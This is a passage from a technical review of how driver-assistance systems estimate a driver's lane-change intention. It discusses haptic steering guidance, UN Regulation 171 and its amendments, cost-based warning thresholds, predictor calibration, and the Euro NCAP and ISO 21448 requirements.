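Lane changes are harder, and the study didn't include any. A roundabout exit can be as much as 40° to the side. On a motorway, drivers mostly look about two seconds ahead, which is 56 m at 100 km/h. At that distance, the middle of the left lane is only 3.6° from the middle of the driver's own, and the study's eye tracker had a typical error of 5°, so it couldn't distinguish the final look at the new path from an ordinary look at the road. A car would have to rely on the earlier mirror check, which is ambiguous by itself. If the car had just proposed a lane change, a mirror glance followed by a look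 ahead would be better evidence of consent, but it could equally mean that the driver had looked and decided against it.

Misread glances matter less if the driver can easily stop the car. In half of the groups, drivers could brake without switching the system off. Among drivers whose car relied on gaze, those who could do this braked in 25% of potentially hazardous situations, such as pedestrians standing beside a crossing, compared with 13% for those whose braking switched the system off. Every driver also stepped in when the car set off at the wrong moment. That is encouraging, but 50 minutes in a simulated car that makes regular mistakes probably keeps people more alert than months of uneventful motorway driving.

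### Haptic guidance that changes its target

Haptic guidance falls between lane centring and manual steering. A motor applies a force that the driver feels through the wheel and can overrule. Ordinary lane-keeping guidance pushes the car towards the middle of the lane, so it resists a driver who wants to change lanes.

Yan and colleagues solved this by estimating the driver's intention. Their neural network uses the last three seconds of its six inputs to predict whether the car will cross a lane line in the next three seconds. They trained it on 432 lane changes by nine drivers in a simulator, and it was right 94.8% of the time on later driving by three of them. When it predicts a lane change and the driver isn't resisting the wheel, the guidance plots a curve into the next lane and pushes the car along it.

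Twelve other people then drove 8 km of straight simulated road at about 70 km/h, once without help and once with each of six settings. The guidance was either strong enough to steer the car by itself or 40% of that, and the curve took 4, 6 or 8 s. Drivers wandered less within their lane at both strengths, and they changed lanes faster with every setting except the weak 8 s one. With that setting, they overshot the middle of the new lane more than they did unaided, whereas the strong 8 s setting reduced the overshoot. Drivers worked harder at the wheel with the strong 4 s setting, probably because the curve was sharper than they wanted. Yan and colleagues prefer the strong 6 s setting.

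The unaided drive always came first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. A more serious limitation is that the design gives guidance based on a predicted lane change without checking the target lane, so it would help the driver behind the lorry pull out in front of the car she hasn't seen.

The design does deal with wrong predictions. It compares the driver's torque with its own, and if the two push in opposite directions and their intended paths diverge enough, it reduces its strength. Starting from full strength, the force follows

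*K* = ½ − ½ tanh(4(*t* − 1))

where *t* is the time in seconds since the conflict began. The force is down to half after one second and almost zero after two, and the system then goes back to keeping the current lane. Yan and colleagues show this happening when the network wrongly predicted a lane change for one driver, and report that the adjustment worked every time it detected a conflict. They don't say how many wrong predictions there were.

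*Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama, 2015) treats conflict between the driver and the steering guidance as the sign of a lane change, without using a predictor. The method multiplies the torque from each by the car's sideways speed, which gives a positive score when the torque pushes the way the car is moving. If the driver steers left, the car moves left at 0.5 m/s and the guidance pulls right with 1 N·m, the guidance scores −0.5. The two scores, averaged over a short period, give four possible states.

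| | Driver pushes with the movement | Driver pushes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance pushes with the movement | They cooperate | The guidance leads |
| Guidance pushes against it | The driver leads and the guidance resists | Neither is steering (rare) |

When the driver steers against the guidance, the guidance weakens. Once it falls to 30% of its normal strength, the system infers that the driver intends to change lanes and moves its target 3 m sideways, to the middle of the next lane.

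Nishimura and colleagues compared this rule with no assistance and with a simpler rule that changes the target when the car is less than 1.5 s from the line. Five men aged 22 or 23 tried all three in each of two scenarios on a desktop simulator at 60 km/h.

| | No assistance | Conflict rule | 1.5 s rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical distance from lane centre, passing one vehicle | 0.35 m | 0.22 m | 0.11 m |
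| Typical distance from lane centre, passing three vehicles | 0.34 m | 0.19 m | 0.19 m |
| Driver's peak torque, passing one vehicle | 1.42 N·m | 1.52 N·m | 1.55 N·m |
| Driver's peak torque, passing three vehicles | 1.80 N·m | 2.30 N·m | 2.21 N·m |

Both rules kept the car nearer the middle of the lane, and the conflict rule did this no better than the 1.5 s rule. When drivers passed three vehicles, they had to push about a quarter harder at the peak than without assistance. The conflict rule has the advantage of changing its force gradually, whereas the 1.5 s rule switches sides abruptly, which would be awkward for a driver who changes her mind at the line. With five young men in each scenario, all of these differences are uncertain. The conflict rule also can't act before a lane change begins, because the system detects nothing until the driver has started the change and pushed against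 the wheel.

### Correcting, overriding or changing lanes?

The two systems respond to the driver's resistance in opposite ways. Yan and colleagues' system treats it as a sign that the guidance is wrong and returns to the current lane, while Nishimura and colleagues' system treats it as a sign that the driver wants to change lanes and helps her do so. Each response suits the mistake that system usually makes, but the torque on the wheel may be the same in both cases.

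A driver using lane centring may push the wheel to the left as she comes up beside a wide lorry because she wants half a metre more room, wants to take over the steering, or is starting to change lanes. For the first second, these can look the same to the car's sensors. If the car treats a lane change as a correction within the lane, it pulls her back towards the lorry while she is trying to leave. The worse mistake is to treat a correction as a lane change, which steers her into a lane she hasn't checked and conflicts with the requirement for an explicit command.

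Under UN Regulation 171, a steering input by the driver must override the car's steering, and overriding must not take more than 50 N of effort. The car may also allow small corrections, such as steering around a pothole, without giving up control. Neither provision specifies when a steering input counts as a request to change lanes. The 50 N limit alone can't serve as the threshold, because on a steering wheel 38 cm across it equals a torque of 9.5 N·m, about four times the average peak that Nishimura's drivers needed for a complete lane change against the guidance.

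A mirror check before the driver pushes on the wheel makes it more likely that she is changing lanes, and a turn signal makes it almost certain. Without either, the safest response is probably the one in Yan's design, where the car's steering force fades and the driver steers, but the car doesn't choose a new lane for her. The force has to fade quickly. In an earlier experiment that Yan and colleagues describe, drivers swerved to avoid a car ahead while lane-keeping guidance pulled against them. They reacted about as fast as unassisted drivers, but strong guidance slightly increased the risk of a collision.

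### How much room the regulation requires

Before an assisted lane change, the car must have enough information about the traffic in front, beside and behind. The indicators must normally flash for at least three seconds before a front tyre crosses the line. At that crossing, a vehicle approaching in the target lane must be far enough back that its driver can avoid getting too close by braking at no more than 3 m/s². In numbers, the gap has to be at least

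gap = Δ*v* × *A* + Δ*v*² / (2 × 3) + *v* × 1

where Δ*v* is the closing speed and *v* the speed of the car changing lanes, both in m/s. The last term keeps the vehicles one second apart. *A* is the time before the other driver starts to brake. It is 0.4 s if the sensors have had the whole width of the approaching vehicle in view for at least a second while the car moved sideways, and 1.4 s otherwise.

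For the driver at 100 km/h and a car approaching at 130 km/h, the required gap is 43 m, or 51 m with the longer delay. This is much stricter than the Duisburg-Essen warning. A car 46 m behind when she starts the lane change is just far enough away not to trigger that warning. By the time her tyre reaches the line, about 1.8 s later on Wakasugi's simulated path, the car would be 31 m behind, which is too close for a partly automated car to be allowed to make the same lane change.

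The rule protects less well against vehicles that the sensors can't detect. The car must assume that one is approaching at the edge of its rear detection range, but only at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. If the car itself is travelling at 100 km/h, a rear range of 43 m would satisfy that calculation. A vehicle approaching at 200 km/h on an unrestricted German motorway would need a gap of 168 m. The regulation leaves responsibility with the driver, who has to use her mirrors to spot fast vehicles beyond the sensors' range.

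### Hands, eyes and the amendments

UN Regulation 171 also requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes, and the sensors for this could feed an intention estimate too. Above 10 km/h, the original version sets a latest time for each step if the driver looks away from everything relevant to driving:

- After 5 s, the car asks her to look at the road.
- After 8 s, it repeats the request more forcefully, with a sound or vibration.
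- After 13 s, it tells her to take control.
- After 18 s, it starts bringing itself to a safe stop.

At 100 km/h the car covers 500 m in those 18 s. A driver who takes her hands off the wheel gets a hands-on request after 5 s, or after up to 10 s if her eyes are on the road. The car can't start a manoeuvre while any such warning is active. It must also stay in its lane whenever it temporarily can't detect whether the driver is looking. That could prevent lane changes for careful drivers, because the cabin camera tested by Shabani and Farhani often lost track of the driver's eyes during blind-spot checks. The regulation lets the car use head posture when it can't determine gaze, which should help.

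Since then, the rules have moved towards letting the car do more by itself.

| Version | Status | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | In force since September 2024 | Driver-initiated and driver-confirmed lane changes, with hands on the wheel |
| 01 series of amendments | Binding since 26 September 2025 | Hands-off lane keeping and lane changing on motorways; system-initiated lane changes with hands on |
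| 02 series of amendments | Adopted in June 2026 | System-initiated manoeuvres with hands off on motorways, and with hands on elsewhere |

The date for the 01 series comes from a United Nations notice (2025), and the description from MLIT's *DCAS（縦・横方向の運行補助機能）について（UN-R171 関係）* (2025), a briefing by Japan's transport ministry. The regulation's original text had headings for system-initiated manoeuvres but almost no rules under them. The countries applying the regulation later voted 41 to 0 for a proposal that removed those references to avoid misreadings, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

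The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) sets out what the 02 series allows and recommends that the EU support it. The committee that votes on UN vehicle rules adopted the 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Countries have six months after being notified of an amendment to object, and it takes effect only if too few do, so the 02 series can't be in force before late December 2026.

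When the working party on automated vehicles discussed the draft in January, Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but said that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring these systems too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked a similar question. The head of the task force that wrote the amendments replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to fix safety faults in the previous one. This explains the frequent changes but does not provide the evidence they asked for. The chair said the working party would welcome safety data from all delegations.

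The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation in Brussels, also criticises the new UN rules for allowing a car to overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, including on city streets if her hands are on the wheel (*UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, 2026).

If a car overtakes while the driver's hands are in her lap, she gives it neither steering torque nor a turn signal. Her eyes and head are then the only evidence of whether she agrees, so it matters how long she may look away. A proposed supplement to the 01 series, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would bar the car from starting a manoeuvre once the driver has been disengaged for more than two seconds. It would also extend hands-off driving, at up to 130 km/h, to "highway-like" roads, which have at least two lanes, a barrier or other separation from oncoming traffic, and no at-grade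 junctions. The working party sent the supplement to a vote in November 2026.

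## How should a system act on an estimate that may be wrong?

A lane-change predictor can miss a manoeuvre the driver is about to make, predict one she doesn't intend, choose the wrong side, or predict correctly but too late. The harm depends on what the system does with the estimate. A false prediction that triggers a spoken "collision risk" warning annoys the driver, but if the same prediction silences a lane-departure alert, a driver who is falling asleep may leave the road.

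### Which mistakes do the most harm

The table combines the four errors with the three uses of the estimate: triggering a warning, suppressing a lane-departure alert and approving a manoeuvre.

| Error | Trigger a warning | Suppress an alert | Approve a manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed intention | No warning, or a late one (protection lost) | Alert during a deliberate lane change (nuisance) | Approval for staying put while she moves (harmful) |
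| False intention | Needless warning (nuisance) | No alert when the car drifts (protection lost) | Approval for a move she hadn't planned (nuisance, unless it tempts her) |
| Wrong direction | System checks the wrong lane (protection lost) | Alert on the side she is moving to (nuisance) | Approval for the wrong lane (harmful) |
| Late detection | Warning after she has started (some protection lost) | Alert before the system falls silent (nuisance) | Approval after the move (nuisance) |

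"Harmful" means the driver may be worse off than with no system, because the display has given her a reason to move. "Protection lost" means she is worse off than with an ordinary ungated warning, which would have come on. A nuisance leaves her as safe as before, at least until repeated nuisances make her trust the system less.

Wrongly approving a lane change is therefore the worst error, and failing to warn a drifting driver is the next worst. A driver who changes lanes on purpose has usually looked first, so the warning is a second safeguard, but for a driver who drifts because she is drowsy or reading a message, it is the only one.

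### A missed left change and a missed right change

The consequences of a missed lane change depend heavily on what the system does next. With the Duisburg-Essen thresholds, if the forest wrongly predicts lane keeping, Tanshi and Söffker's system still warns about a car behind in the left lane, but at a TTC of 3.5 s instead of 5.5 s. The table is based on the assumption that the driver crosses the line 2.5 s after she starts to move and that both cars hold their speed.

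| TTC when she starts | Delay caused by the miss | TTC when she crosses |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 s | 2 s | 3 s |
| 4.5 s | 1 s | 2 s |
| 3.5 s or less | None | 1 s or less |

A missed prediction delays the warning most when the approaching car is least dangerous. A driver who starts with a TTC of 5.5 s crosses the line with 3 s left, which just meets the standard on which the thresholds are based. The missed prediction matters more at a starting TTC of 4.5 s. With Wakasugi's slow response times, the driver would begin to steer back 2.2 s after setting off, just before the centre of her car crossed the line. With a correct prediction, she would begin to steer back after 1.2 s.

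If the system fails to predict a change to the right lane, it gives no warning about that lane and may even show an approval. Suppose the driver has passed the lorry and wants to move back, but a faster car is coming up in the right lane with a TTC of 3 s. If the other lanes are clear and the forest predicts lane keeping, the conditions for the lane-keeping approval are met. The image means that staying in the current lane is safe, but a driver about to move right could easily read it as permission to do so.

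The rule therefore relies on the prediction most for right lane changes. Deng's best methods detected right changes later than left ones, and right changes produced most of the near misses in the trial.

Adding a lane-keeping threshold for the car behind on the right would be a repair with little downside. Adding one for the vehicle ahead on the right would cause many unwanted warnings, because the system would sound for every lorry the driver overtook. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, a 3.5 s threshold would trigger the warning 17.5 m behind each lorry.

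The published approval conditions for a right change list the vehicles ahead, behind and in the left lane, but none in the right lane. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the right-change warnings cover the right lane and each approval threshold should be 2 s above the matching warning threshold. Software that followed the printed list could approve a move to the right while warning about a car there.

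### Putting a price on mistakes

Designers can decide when to act by comparing costs. Let *p* be the probability that the driver is about to make the manoeuvre, *B* the harm that a warning would then avoid, and *C* the cost of a needless alarm. The system should warn if

*p* × *B* > *C*

that is, if *p* exceeds *C* / *B*. The rule counts the cost of the alarm nearly every time, which is fair because even a driver who is about to move has usually seen the other car.

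The car 40 m behind the driver in the left lane has a TTC of 4.8 s. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers about to pull out have overlooked such a car one time in 50, that a warning would make half of those who overlooked it turn back, and that cutting in is as bad as 1,000 needless alarms. Then *B* = 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 alarms, and the system should warn once *p* passes 10%. The table repeats the calculation for a more distant car and a closer one.

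| Car in the left lane | Harm of cutting in, in needless alarms | *B* | Warn if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind, TTC 9 s | 50 | 0.5 | Never |
| TTC 4.8 s | 1,000 | 10 | 10% |
| Nearly alongside | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The more dangerous the other car, the less sure the system needs to be about the manoeuvre before it warns the driver. A fixed cut-off, such as the 78.4% at which Heine and colleagues' method recognises a left change, would be far too high for a car nearly alongside, where the threshold is 1%. In the illustrative hour, 20 of the 1,440 windows of 2.5 s, or 1.4%, come just before a lane change. This is above 1%, so the rule recommends a warning for such a car even without any sign of intention, and a blind-spot light already gives one. A silent light annoys drivers less than a voice does, so it would make sense to light a symbol at a low probability and speak only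 at a higher one.

The Duisburg-Essen system does neither, because it acts only on the manoeuvre that the most trees in its forest predict. Suppose four of 30 trees, or 13%, predict a left change and the other 26 predict lane keeping. With the numbers above, 13% would justify a warning about the car 40 m behind, but the system predicts lane keeping and gives no warning. Choosing the most likely manoeuvre is the best policy only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

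Whether to suppress a warning depends on a different probability, *d*, that the line crossing is deliberate. Silence spares the driver one needless alarm if the crossing is deliberate, but loses the benefit of the alert if it is a drift. Suppose that, without an alert, one drift in 50 ends in a crash as bad as 10,000 needless alarms, and that the alert would prevent half of these crashes. The alert's benefit per drift is then equivalent to avoiding 0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 100 needless alarms, so silence is better only if *d* exceeds 100/101, or about 99%.

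For an approval, the crucial probability is *s*, that the lane really is free. Suppose a correct approval is worth as much as avoiding one needless alarm. A wrong one leads the driver to skip her own check one time in ten, and the overlooked car may be right beside her. The expected harm is 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 alarms, and the approval pays only if

*s* × 1 > (1 − *s*) × 1,000

which means that *s* must exceed 99.9%. If the harm were ten times smaller, the threshold would still be 99%.

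So a warning can be worth giving even if nine out of ten predictions behind it are false, but an approval has to be right about the lane 999 times out of 1,000. If a car were in the way one time in five, a sensor that overlooks one car in 100 would fail that standard, because about one approval in 400 would be wrong. Nobody has measured these benefits and harms for lane-change displays, but the thresholds are far apart because a correct approval is worth so little compared with the harm a wrong one can do.

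### Weighing a prediction by what depends on it

Under the cost rule, a system's response should depend on how much its uncertainty could change the right decision, as well as on how uncertain it is. If the left lane is empty for 200 m, it doesn't matter whether the driver is about to pull out, but even a small chance of this matters a great deal when a car is 10 m behind in that lane.

Huang, McGill and colleagues (2020), in *CARPAL*, built a system on this principle at the Toyota Research Institute and MIT. The driver steers, while software predicts her path and can take over if it finds a much better one. A neural network uses the front camera, steering angle, acceleration and recent path to predict a range of paths for the next three seconds. During training, the researchers score ten sampled paths with a measure they call utility. For each position on a path, it is

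utility = safety + 0.1 × agreement with the driver's intention

The safety term rises with the distance to the nearest obstacle and then levels off, so going from 1 m to 2 m matters much more than going from 20 m to 30 m. The intention term is higher where the driver is more likely to go. A planner then produces ten backup paths that avoid obstacles while staying close to the driver's apparent intention. The researchers add and remove obstacles at random during planning because a real planner would sometimes receive wrong information.

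Calculating all this takes about half a second, which is too slow for a moving car. The network therefore learns to estimate the results directly, in about 9 ms. It outputs the average utility of the driver's predicted paths and of the backup paths, and how much each varies. The decision rule is short:

- If the driver's predicted paths are at least as good on average as the backup, do nothing.
- If the backup is better and both estimates vary little, take over.
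- If the backup is better but either estimate varies a lot, warn the driver.

A warning thus needs less certainty than an intervention, as the cost rule suggests. Huang and colleagues justify this by saying people tolerate human errors more readily than errors by an automated system.

The researchers compared CARPAL with two other methods. One assumed that the car would keep its present velocity and intervened if this would bring it within 1.6 m of an obstacle. The other also looked for near collisions, but intervened only when it estimated that its path prediction would be accurate. It often failed to intervene when it should have, because it held back whenever its prediction was uncertain, and it did worse than the simple velocity rule. CARPAL detected more of the dangerous cases than either method at a given rate of false interventions. In risky scenarios it improved utility by 35.6% on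 average, but utility is the researchers' own score, so this can't be converted into a number of crashes.

The risky scenarios were also artificial. The 30 hours of city driving came from a safety driver who never got into trouble, so the researchers altered 10% of the test data by lengthening the car's path by 20% or inserting false obstacles into the camera image. They scored only the choice between taking over and doing nothing, and illustrated the warnings with a few examples. The system had no rear sensors, so it couldn't detect the car coming up behind the driver in the left lane. The principle would carry over to lane changes, but the result is weak evidence of how well it would work there.

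CARPAL measures certainty by how much its own estimates vary. If the network's estimates vary little but are wrong, the system takes over when it shouldn't. Any method that measures certainty this way has the same weakness.

### When 90% doesn't mean 90%

The cost rule works only if the probabilities are right. A predictor is well calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. A predictor can be accurate without being well calibrated.

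Roitberg, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?*, tested calibration in two video networks that recognise what a person in the car is doing, such as sitting still or taking a laptop out of a bag. They sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) combines the gaps:

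ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

where *n*ᵢ is the number of predictions in group *i* and *N* the total. The table gives the error on the test data for both networks, before and after two corrections.

| Network and correction | All activities | Rare activities |
|---|---|---|
| P3D, uncorrected | 21.1% | 37.3% |
| P3D, one fixed correction | 6.4% | 21.1% |
| P3D, correction for each clip | 5.3% | 19.9% |
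| I3D, uncorrected | 16.0% | 43.3% |
| I3D, one fixed correction | 8.6% | 32.4% |
| I3D, correction for each clip | 6.0% | 23.6% |

Both networks were overconfident, often giving a probability of more than 90% to answers that were right much less often. Roitberg and colleagues attribute this mainly to training, where each example has a single right answer with a probability of 100% and a large network learns to copy that certainty.

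The fixed correction, called temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Suppose the raw scores are 4 for a left change and 1 each for lane keeping and a right change. Without the correction, the network would give the left change a probability of 91%. Dividing all the scores by 2 lowers this to 69%. The left change is still the most likely manoeuvre, so accuracy stays the same, but the system acts on a lower probability. The other correction uses a small extra network to choose a divisor for each clip.

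These networks recognised activities, not intended lane changes, so the percentages don't apply to predicting lane changes. The result for rare activities is still worrying because personal lane-change models have a similar shortage of examples. The rarest activity had 19 examples and the most common had 2,797, and even the better correction left an error of 20% or more.

*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* measured the calibration of lane-change predictions, using drone recordings of German motorway traffic. The two uncorrected versions of the predictor had calibration errors of 9.3% and 5.6%. The best correction, isotonic regression, cut these to 3.6% and 2.2% with almost no effect on accuracy. It uses separate data to fit a step function that never decreases and converts each raw probability into the observed frequency.

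When the more accurate version gave a lane change a probability between 20% and 40%, lane changes happened considerably more often than that. Drivers could lose warnings, because a threshold that weighs missed warnings against false alarms may well fall in this range. Such a gap in one range can exist even when the average error is 5.6%.

A bigger difficulty is that the tests used equal numbers of lane changes and lane-keeping moments. In the illustrative hour, the odds that a window comes just before a lane change are 20 to 1,420. If an estimate of 90% is well calibrated on balanced data, the evidence behind it multiplies the odds by nine. On the road, that gives odds of 180 to 1,420, or a probability of 11%. An engineer who took the 90% at face value would think a lane change was very likely, when its probability was barely above the 10% threshold in the example.

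Missing data can also produce false confidence. In the motorway recordings, an empty position beside the car appears as a vehicle 250 m away at the same speed. If software fills the gap left by a failed sensor with the same value, the model can't distinguish an unseen car from an empty lane. When the researchers removed 80% of the information about surrounding vehicles, using each vehicle's last known position worked best, with 94.1% accuracy, against 92.0% for treating the gap as an empty lane. The difference is small for a prediction of intention, but an approval display that confuses "no data" with "no car" would show a lane as clear when it contains a car the sensors missed.

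### Euro NCAP's conditions for holding back

Euro NCAP's scoring rules cover the suppression of lane warnings and interventions. Its *Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026), in the version published in July, defines Driver Intention Monitoring as a system "effective at distinguishing intentional from unintentional lane crossing" that suppresses unwanted warnings and interventions. The definition sets no minimum detection rate or limit on false alarms. The protocol instead controls the harm from a wrong estimate through its Driver State Link, which ties the strength of lane support to the driver's condition.

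A carmaker can earn three of the protocol's five "driver acceptance" points for the link. To do so, it must keep lane support at normal strength in most situations and may reduce it in only one.

| Situation | Lane support |
|---|---|
| Driver distracted, drowsy, asleep or otherwise impaired | Normal |
| Driver's state unknown | Normal again in under 1 s |
| Car leaving its lane at a road edge | Normal |
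| Oncoming or overtaking traffic in the way | Normal |
| Driver attentive, but no input that suggests a deliberate move | Normal |
| Driver attentive and unimpaired, with inputs that suggest a deliberate move, and none of the dangers above | Reduced |

At reduced strength, the car either doesn't steer back or resists the driver much less. Even at normal strength, an attentive driver must be able to overrule the steering with a torque of about 3 N·m, with a provisional tolerance of 0.5 N·m. That is around a third of the torque that a force at UN Regulation 171's 50 N limit produces on an ordinary steering wheel.

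Requiring two kinds of evidence is a good way to approach the 99% that suppression needs. Suppose the intention monitor misclassifies one drift in 20 as deliberate, and the driver monitor misclassifies one inattentive driver in 20 as attentive. If the errors are independent, both monitors will be wrong in one drift out of 400. But the errors won't always be independent. A daydreaming driver may look straight ahead and turn the wheel slightly, and both monitors could then be wrong.

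Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) defines a long distraction as a single look away from the road lasting three to four seconds, and a short distraction as repeated glances that add up to ten seconds within half a minute. A long look at the driver's mirrors counts as a distraction too. This may cause trouble for careful drivers, because the lane departure protocol requires the system to return to normal strength in time to prevent a departure during any look away from the road of up to four seconds. A driver who studies the door mirror for two seconds and pulls out without signalling could therefore meet resistance, although the mirror check is one of the best signs that she means to change lanes. The resistance is still right for safety, since she wouldn't be looking where the car was going.

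Euro NCAP makes an exception if a camera can follow the driver's head but not her eyes. The car may still reduce its lane support based on an indirect intention monitor, presumably one that uses steering and similar signals, as long as it tells the driver within ten seconds that the monitoring has degraded. This is the weakest part of the scheme, because a driver who reads a phone with her head up looks attentive to such a camera, and the decision then depends entirely on the indirect monitor.

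Euro NCAP's collision tests require a system to prevent a crash both when the car drifts out of its lane and when the driver appears to be changing lanes deliberately. In the overtaking tests, which imitate a deliberate lane change, the indicator comes on about a second before the car starts to steer. The car then moves towards the next lane at 0.5 to 0.7 m/s in the standard tests, while another car or a motorcycle approaches in that lane 10 km/h faster than the test car. To pass, the test car must avoid touching the other vehicle and stay more than 0.3 m clear of a motorcycle.

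Under these rules, emergency lane keeping must stay active when the driver signals if another vehicle is in the way, whereas many lane-departure warnings switch off when the driver signals. This makes sense because the signal shows only that the driver wants to move, not that she has seen the other vehicle. At a closing speed of 10 km/h, the other vehicle gains only 2.8 m each second, so it is already very close when the test car reaches the line. Under the cost rule, the system should act on a vehicle this close at almost any probability of a manoeuvre.

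In the harder versions of these tests, a car that fails to steer clear of another vehicle can still earn half the credit if it has a blind-spot monitor that shows that vehicle and is on by default. The monitor's warning doesn't depend on a prediction of the driver's next manoeuvre, so a wrong prediction can't make it fail.

### What ISO 21448 would require

Euro NCAP's scores reward particular behaviour in particular tests. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers the wider problem of systems that are dangerous even though nothing has broken. It aims for the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in the specification or components that don't perform well enough. According to SIS's *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten*, the Swedish edition, the standard excludes cyberattacks and the faults that a companion standard, ISO 26262,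 covers. ISO 21448 therefore applies when a random forest misclassifies an unsignalled lane change, while a radar failure falls under ISO 26262.

Engineers who apply the standard look for triggering conditions. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a triggering condition as a combination of circumstances that makes a component produce a dangerously wrong output, which then contributes to dangerous behaviour by the whole vehicle. In an intention-triggered system, such chains of events might look like this.

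| Triggering condition | Wrong output | Dangerous result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver moves right without signalling | Forest predicts lane keeping | No warning about a car in the right lane |
| Spray hides the car behind | Risk check finds the lane free | Approval to move left |
| Drowsy driver drifts with a small turn of the wheel | Monitor infers a deliberate move | No lane-departure alert |

The first chain has both kinds of weakness, because the forest performs badly and the specification has no right-lane thresholds to fall back on. Improving the forest would make the failure rarer, but adding a threshold for the car behind would make it less serious and would be much easier to test.

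The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. The aim, according to *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), is to find the unknown unsafe scenarios and then make them safe. The simulator drivers found such a scenario when they pointed out that the car directly behind might pull out too. If the risk in a known scenario is unacceptable, the developers have to change the function before they go on to testing, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the process to a pedestrian-braking system.

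ISO 21448 also covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) describes misuse as using a system in a way its maker didn't intend, and notes that misunderstanding the system can lead to it. A driver who skips the mirror check because the windscreen shows an approval fits this description closely. Telling her in the owner's manual to check anyway would be a poor solution, since the maker has foreseen the problem and built the display that encourages it. Developers would have to test how often drivers skip the check, and change the display if they skip it too often.

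The standard offers guidance and a framework for arguing that a system is safe, but the carmaker still has to choose the numbers and defend them. Defending the ones in the cost example could take a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that fewer than one approval in 1,000 is wrong, testers would need about 3,000 approvals with no errors, each checked against an independent record of where the other vehicles were. At 20 lane changes an hour, with one approval each, that is about 150 hours of driving. Testers would have to start again after any substantial change to the sensors or the risk check.

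Personal models are even harder to validate. If a driver's model missed none of her 40 lane changes, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 7%. A manufacturer that wanted stronger evidence would need hundreds of lane changes from each driver before letting the system withhold warnings based on its estimate. Until then, the system could use the estimate to warn the driver earlier and leave the ordinary warnings on.
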